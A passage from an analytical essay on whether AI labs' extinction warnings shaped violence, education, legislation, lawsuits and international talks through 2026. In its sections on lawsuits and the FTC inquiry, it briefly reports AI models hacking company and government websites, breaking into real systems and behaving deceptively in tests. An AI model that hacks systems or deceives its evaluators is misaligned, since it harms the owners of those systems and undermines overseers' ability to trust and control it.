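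Violence is rare but much more serious. Gizmodo reports that the man charged with throwing an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home in 2026 was a 20-year-old from Texas, and that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. According to the Wall Street Journal, he had called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who faces a murder charge over the killing of a health insurance executive. That remark and the anti-AI document that police say he was carrying make hostility to AI a likely motive. But the charge is unproven, and these details do not show whether he was responding to a lab's warnings, to those of its critics, or to something else.

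Two days later, two people allegedly fired a gun near the house. The first suspects left jail while police continued to investigate, and no motive is known, so it is too early to call this a second attack over AI. A single attack with a probable motive is a good reason to protect executives, but it can't show how much violence the warnings cause, or whether more measured warnings would have caused less.

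Fewer Americans are enrolling in computer science, but students can have good reason to avoid the subject even if they don't expect AGI. Job prospects for young workers have already worsened in programming and other occupations exposed to AI. A student who switches to nursing because recent graduates can't find coding jobs is reacting to the labour market, although forecasts like Amodei's may add to the worry. If many students thought AGI would soon make all study pointless, enrolment should fall in other subjects too.

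The claim that people leave university early because of AI rests on weaker evidence. Jasmine Sun's story about doctoral students at Berkeley is one person's account of one group, and those students were leaving to take jobs at the labs. Beliefs about AI could either raise or lower saving. People who expect extinction, or abundance for everyone, have less reason to save for retirement, while people who expect to lose their jobs to AI have more, particularly if they think only shareholders will prosper. To measure the effect on saving, researchers would need to ask the same households about their timelines and savings over several years.

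Polls about AI are also weak evidence about mental health. A person can tell a pollster that they are very concerned about human survival and then not think about it for a month. Standard anxiety questionnaires measure symptoms instead, such as how often in the past two weeks someone couldn't stop worrying. Even if those symptoms rose among people who fear AI, that wouldn't show that the warnings had made them anxious, because anxious people may also be quicker to fear AI.

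## What warnings have done to law and policy

Critics blame the labs' warnings for producing badly aimed rules, provoking a backlash that discredits later warnings, and speeding up the race to build AI. Laws, hearing records and court filings can help check these claims. But much of what people call AI policy consists of speeches, vetoed bills and pending lawsuits, which can show what officials and campaigners want without changing what the labs must do.

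### Which dangers the rules address

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. Lennard found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. In experiments, extinction headlines didn't make readers care less about present harms, but such warnings could still distract lawmakers.

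Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that they shaped how senators understood AI and the government's role in it. The industry may have had too much influence, but the hearings were not all about extinction, since one covered the future of journalism and another covered election deepfakes.

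President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. It defined those models partly by whether they could help people make biological weapons or carry out major cyberattacks, or could evade human control. These dangers were similar to those Amodei had described to the Senate that July. The order also dealt with workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. According to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), his administration presented such policies as barriers to innovation.

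California's SB 1047 fits the critics' description better. The bill would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train take precautions against mass casualties and against attacks that do at least $500 million of damage, and keep the ability to shut a model down. It did little about bias, privacy or jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law about only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But the legislators who debated SB 1047 had also passed 17 other AI bills that Newsom signed in the month before the veto, on subjects such as deepfakes and digital copies of actors.

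A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It counts an incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, a threshold far below extinction. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a disaster of roughly this kind by 2050, though SB 53 covers only certain causes, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Publishing plans and reporting incidents also costs developers little, so these requirements can be justified without exaggerating the danger.

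| Measure | Status | Catastrophic risks covered | Present harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Discrimination, privacy, harm to workers and consumers |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 2024 | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Very few |
| Take It Down Act (federal) | Law since May 2025 | None | Sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes |
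| SB 53 (California) | Law since September 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Very few |

State legislation also counts against the claim that warnings of extinction displaced every other concern about AI. The most famous of those warnings came in 2023. That year, state legislators introduced 191 AI bills, a 440% increase on the year before, and enacted 14, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Many of the new laws dealt with one present concern, such as police use of AI, automated profiling or deepfakes in political advertising.

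Hatz and colleagues also surveyed about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and a similar number in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Officials mostly expected familiar harms, such as more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%). OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so the warnings may have had little to do with the change. State policymakers don't seem to have become especially fearful since then. Migineishvili and colleagues found that reports from 18 state AI committees emphasised benefits and discussed risks only briefly.

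None of this evidence shows which laws legislators might have written if they had heard less about extinction. Congress still has no comprehensive privacy law, for example, but it had failed to pass one for years before 2023. The data behind *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) allow a more systematic test. They come from a project that scored more than 1,000 AI laws and other documents on how fully each covers 24 kinds of risk. If warnings displaced attention to present harms, scores for those harms should have fallen after May 2023 relative to scores for catastrophic risks.

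*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) rejects the general claim about distraction but concedes that warnings could distract people if they are abstract, concern only future systems and explicitly play down present harms. Britain is a partial example. Its government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, after warnings about the most advanced models. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics can fairly object to that choice, but the institute's focus on severe risks also led to the tests that confirmed what Claude Mythos Preview could do to a computer network.

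### Sacks and the charge of fear-mongering

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, shared an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company gets regulators to serve its own interests. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic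 of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

The legislative record doesn't support Sacks's claim that Anthropic is responsible for the growth in state AI bills. State bills multiplied in 2023, and many of the laws that followed concerned profiling and deepfakes, which had little to do with Anthropic's warnings about superintelligence. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, but that law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It burdens Anthropic and spares start-ups, which makes it an unlikely way to capture a market. Opponents of SB 1047 had a better case when they argued that it would discourage large companies from releasing open models, which start-ups build on. However, Anthropic's support for that bill was lukewarm, and OpenAI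 opposed it.

Failed warnings are also unlikely to have caused the backlash, because the accusation is about as old as the warnings. In spring 2023 the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt was already describing Altman's statements as a marketing strategy and asking whether "AI doomers" would ever admit they were wrong (Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*). That was before the extinction statement, and too early for that year's warnings to have failed. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, suspicion about motives doesn't require false alarms. A more measured warning might have met the same suspicion, as Clark's did despite its title.

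The hostility to warnings affected federal policy, whatever its cause. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The administration then backed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, under which states that disobeyed could lose federal money. Congress rejected the ban, with the Senate voting 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order couldn't repeal those laws, and SB 53 took effect the following month.

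Industry money went to both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports safeguards. Companies often spend money to avoid regulation, so the opposition would probably have been well funded even if nobody had exaggerated the risks.

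Alarm had spread to both parties in Washington by the afternoon after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, according to Axios. This reaction suggests that earlier warnings had not exhausted politicians' patience. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu, also a Democrat, renewed his push for an AI kill switch. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and one of the loudest advocates of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

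This is good evidence that politicians were still listening. It is weaker evidence that exaggeration had done no damage, because OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face had already unsettled Washington and could have prompted a response even from politicians who had learned to ignore warnings. The politicians had also only made statements. In *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Swenson (2026) reported that two months later Congress had still not regulated the technology, but thought the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might change that.

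### Whether warnings sped up the race

Marcus argues most directly that warnings brought the danger closer. He says people who proclaimed that language models would soon transform the world gave the labs free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the models were critical to the nation's survival. He suggests this may partly explain why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was so aggressive in the dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude.

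Marcus offers this as a possibility, but another explanation is at least as likely. The Pentagon was already using Claude, so its officials could judge the product from experience, and armed forces generally resist suppliers who limit how they use what they buy. The Pentagon also turned to OpenAI when Anthropic wouldn't give way. That suggests it wanted a capable model without conditions, and it could have wanted that regardless of any claims about AGI.

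The philosopher Émile Torres looks further back. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* sets out Torres's argument that people who feared AGI did more than anyone else to start the race to build it:

- **DeepMind:** Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, a conference on the promises and dangers of AGI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke on AGI-related subjects in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. Hassabis then asked the investor Peter Thiel, another of the summit's founders, for money and got $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who considers AGI the biggest risk of the century, invested the next year.
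- **OpenAI:** Altman later wrote, partly in jest, that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".
- **Anthropic:** Tallinn led a $124 million funding round that helped the company get started.
- **xAI:** Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and announced the company four months later.

The evidence is strongest for DeepMind. Nearly every venture capitalist had turned its founders down, so an introduction to a sympathetic billionaire could have decided whether the company got funded. OpenAI's early correspondence also supports Torres. In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman wrote that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. Fear of a dangerous technology in the wrong hands was an explicit reason for founding OpenAI to build that technology.

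Without the warnings, a race to build powerful AI would probably still have begun, perhaps some years later and among companies less interested in safety. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large technology companies began competing for researchers who could build more. In 2017 Google employees, trying to improve machine translation, published the design behind today's language models. Neither advance depended on fear of extinction. Torres's history shows that fearful people helped to start this particular race, but not that there would have been no race without them.

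Even if warnings brought AGI closer, they could have left the world better prepared. Suppose AGI would have taken 20 years without them, with 100 people working on safety each year, or 2,000 researcher-years in total. If the warnings cut the wait to 15 years but doubled the number of safety researchers, the total would rise to 3,000. On this measure, the warnings would do net damage only if they cut the wait by more than half. The real comparison is harder because some safety problems need time more than people, and governments can't pass laws twice as fast.

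Torres's evidence also concerns private beliefs and early investments more than public warnings. The founders thought AGI was possible when most experts dismissed it, which made them both hopeful and afraid. They would presumably have built their companies even if they had sounded less alarmed in public.

National rivalry over AI also predates the labs' best-known warnings. China announced a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. But people have since used talk of superintelligence to argue for faster AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* warned of the dangers of superintelligence and insisted that the United States must reach it before China. In May 2024 four senators proposed studying how likely AGI is and how large its risks are, according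 to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). The same senators called for spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation. Neither proposal was a law, but together they show how easily officials can accept the premise of a warning and still push for faster development.

Rivalry has also been an argument against regulation. Leach found that participants in the Senate hearings dismissed some approaches as infeasible or even anti-American. The Trump administration declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of falling behind China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

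A measured warning would have fed this rivalry too, since it would also have described AI as powerful. Exaggeration probably adds most to the rivalry when it makes superintelligence seem closer, because a government that thinks its rival is two years from building it has much more reason to rush than one that thinks its rival is 20 years away. Exaggerating the chance of extinction should have the opposite effect, if officials believe it, because nobody gains by being first to build something that kills everyone. Marcus's argument is therefore strongest against people who gave dates that were too early, but most scored forecasts of AI's abilities have underestimated progress.

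### The staff letter of July 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier". The signers included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

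The letter is more cautious than the reporting on it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026), a CNN story, said the signers had urged the government to slow AI development, but they had asked for the means to slow it later if necessary. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely could support that request. The letter also gave no probability of disaster, so it is a poor example of an overstated warning, though some signers used much stronger language in their personal comments.

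### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing their most advanced models further. Swenson reports that the complaint relies partly on the companies' acknowledgements that AI could destroy humanity. Amodei had put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Musk spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint also quotes Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world.

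The nonprofits base their case on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers harm to public health and to people's use of property. They allege that five practices are unlawful, including building AGI and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control. No court had ruled on these claims when the press reported the filing.

A company whose chief executive has predicted a one-in-four chance of a very bad outcome will struggle to argue that such an outcome was unforeseeable. But a forecast about future systems doesn't prove that current ones have harmed anyone, and "really, really badly" could include many outcomes short of extinction. The nonprofits seem to recognise this, since they also cite incidents in which AI systems hacked companies and government websites. Public Citizen, one of the four, announced the suit in *Coalition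 of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), whose headline mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction.

State governments have raised present and future dangers in the same lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight other states alleged that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. In these cases, states are using concern about present harm to seek restrictions on future AI, rather than letting future risks displace that concern. It is less clear whether this approach is sound, since a chatbot's encouragement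 of self-harm is little evidence of what a self-improving system would do.

Claims Journal reports that Florida's request was still pending in November. After Florida made the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, because the company was also dealing with its models' break-ins.

Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report of a separate lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, which is a reason for companies that want a joint slowdown to seek government support first.

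Using warnings as evidence in lawsuits could make executives less candid. If a frank estimate of danger might be quoted in a complaint, a company's lawyers will probably advise its leaders not to give one. Both exaggerated and honest warnings would become rarer, and the public would have to rely more on leaks and resignations to learn what insiders think. Publicly traded companies would still have to disclose important risks to investors.

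### The federal inquiry and the statement on Anthropic

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. It had begun its investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The commission wants marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Investigators could therefore compare what the companies told customers about safety with the companies' own records.

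Twelve days later, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, on the same day the company was presenting its share sale to investors. Anthropic had already told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and it said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

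The inquiry followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair helps lead, also ordered AI companies to report such incidents immediately and fix the problems. The administration had dismissed the labs' warnings as fearmongering, but began to act once models had broken into real systems. This suggests that documented incidents persuade sceptical officials more than predictions do, although the earlier warnings may have helped them see the incidents as serious.

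Anthropic has also been criticised by people who share its fears. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023, organised a new statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause unilaterally. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress. They can agree that Anthropic's words and actions conflict while disagreeing about which should change, so not all of the more than 1,000 signatures can be counted as support for the view that the danger is real.

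### Talks in Britain, the United States and China

By late 2026, national leaders were discussing human control of AI, but governments had agreed on little that was binding. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These measures are still only proposals, but they would help against ordinary failures as well as loss of control, so they would be useful even if Burnham is wrong about self-improvement. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come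 before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had asked for a law in September.

The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI, which is some evidence against the claim that warnings only drive rivals to go faster. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

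The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Without a text, neither government can hold the other to it. The White House did publish a much narrower commitment in November 2024, when Biden and Xi shared the view that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
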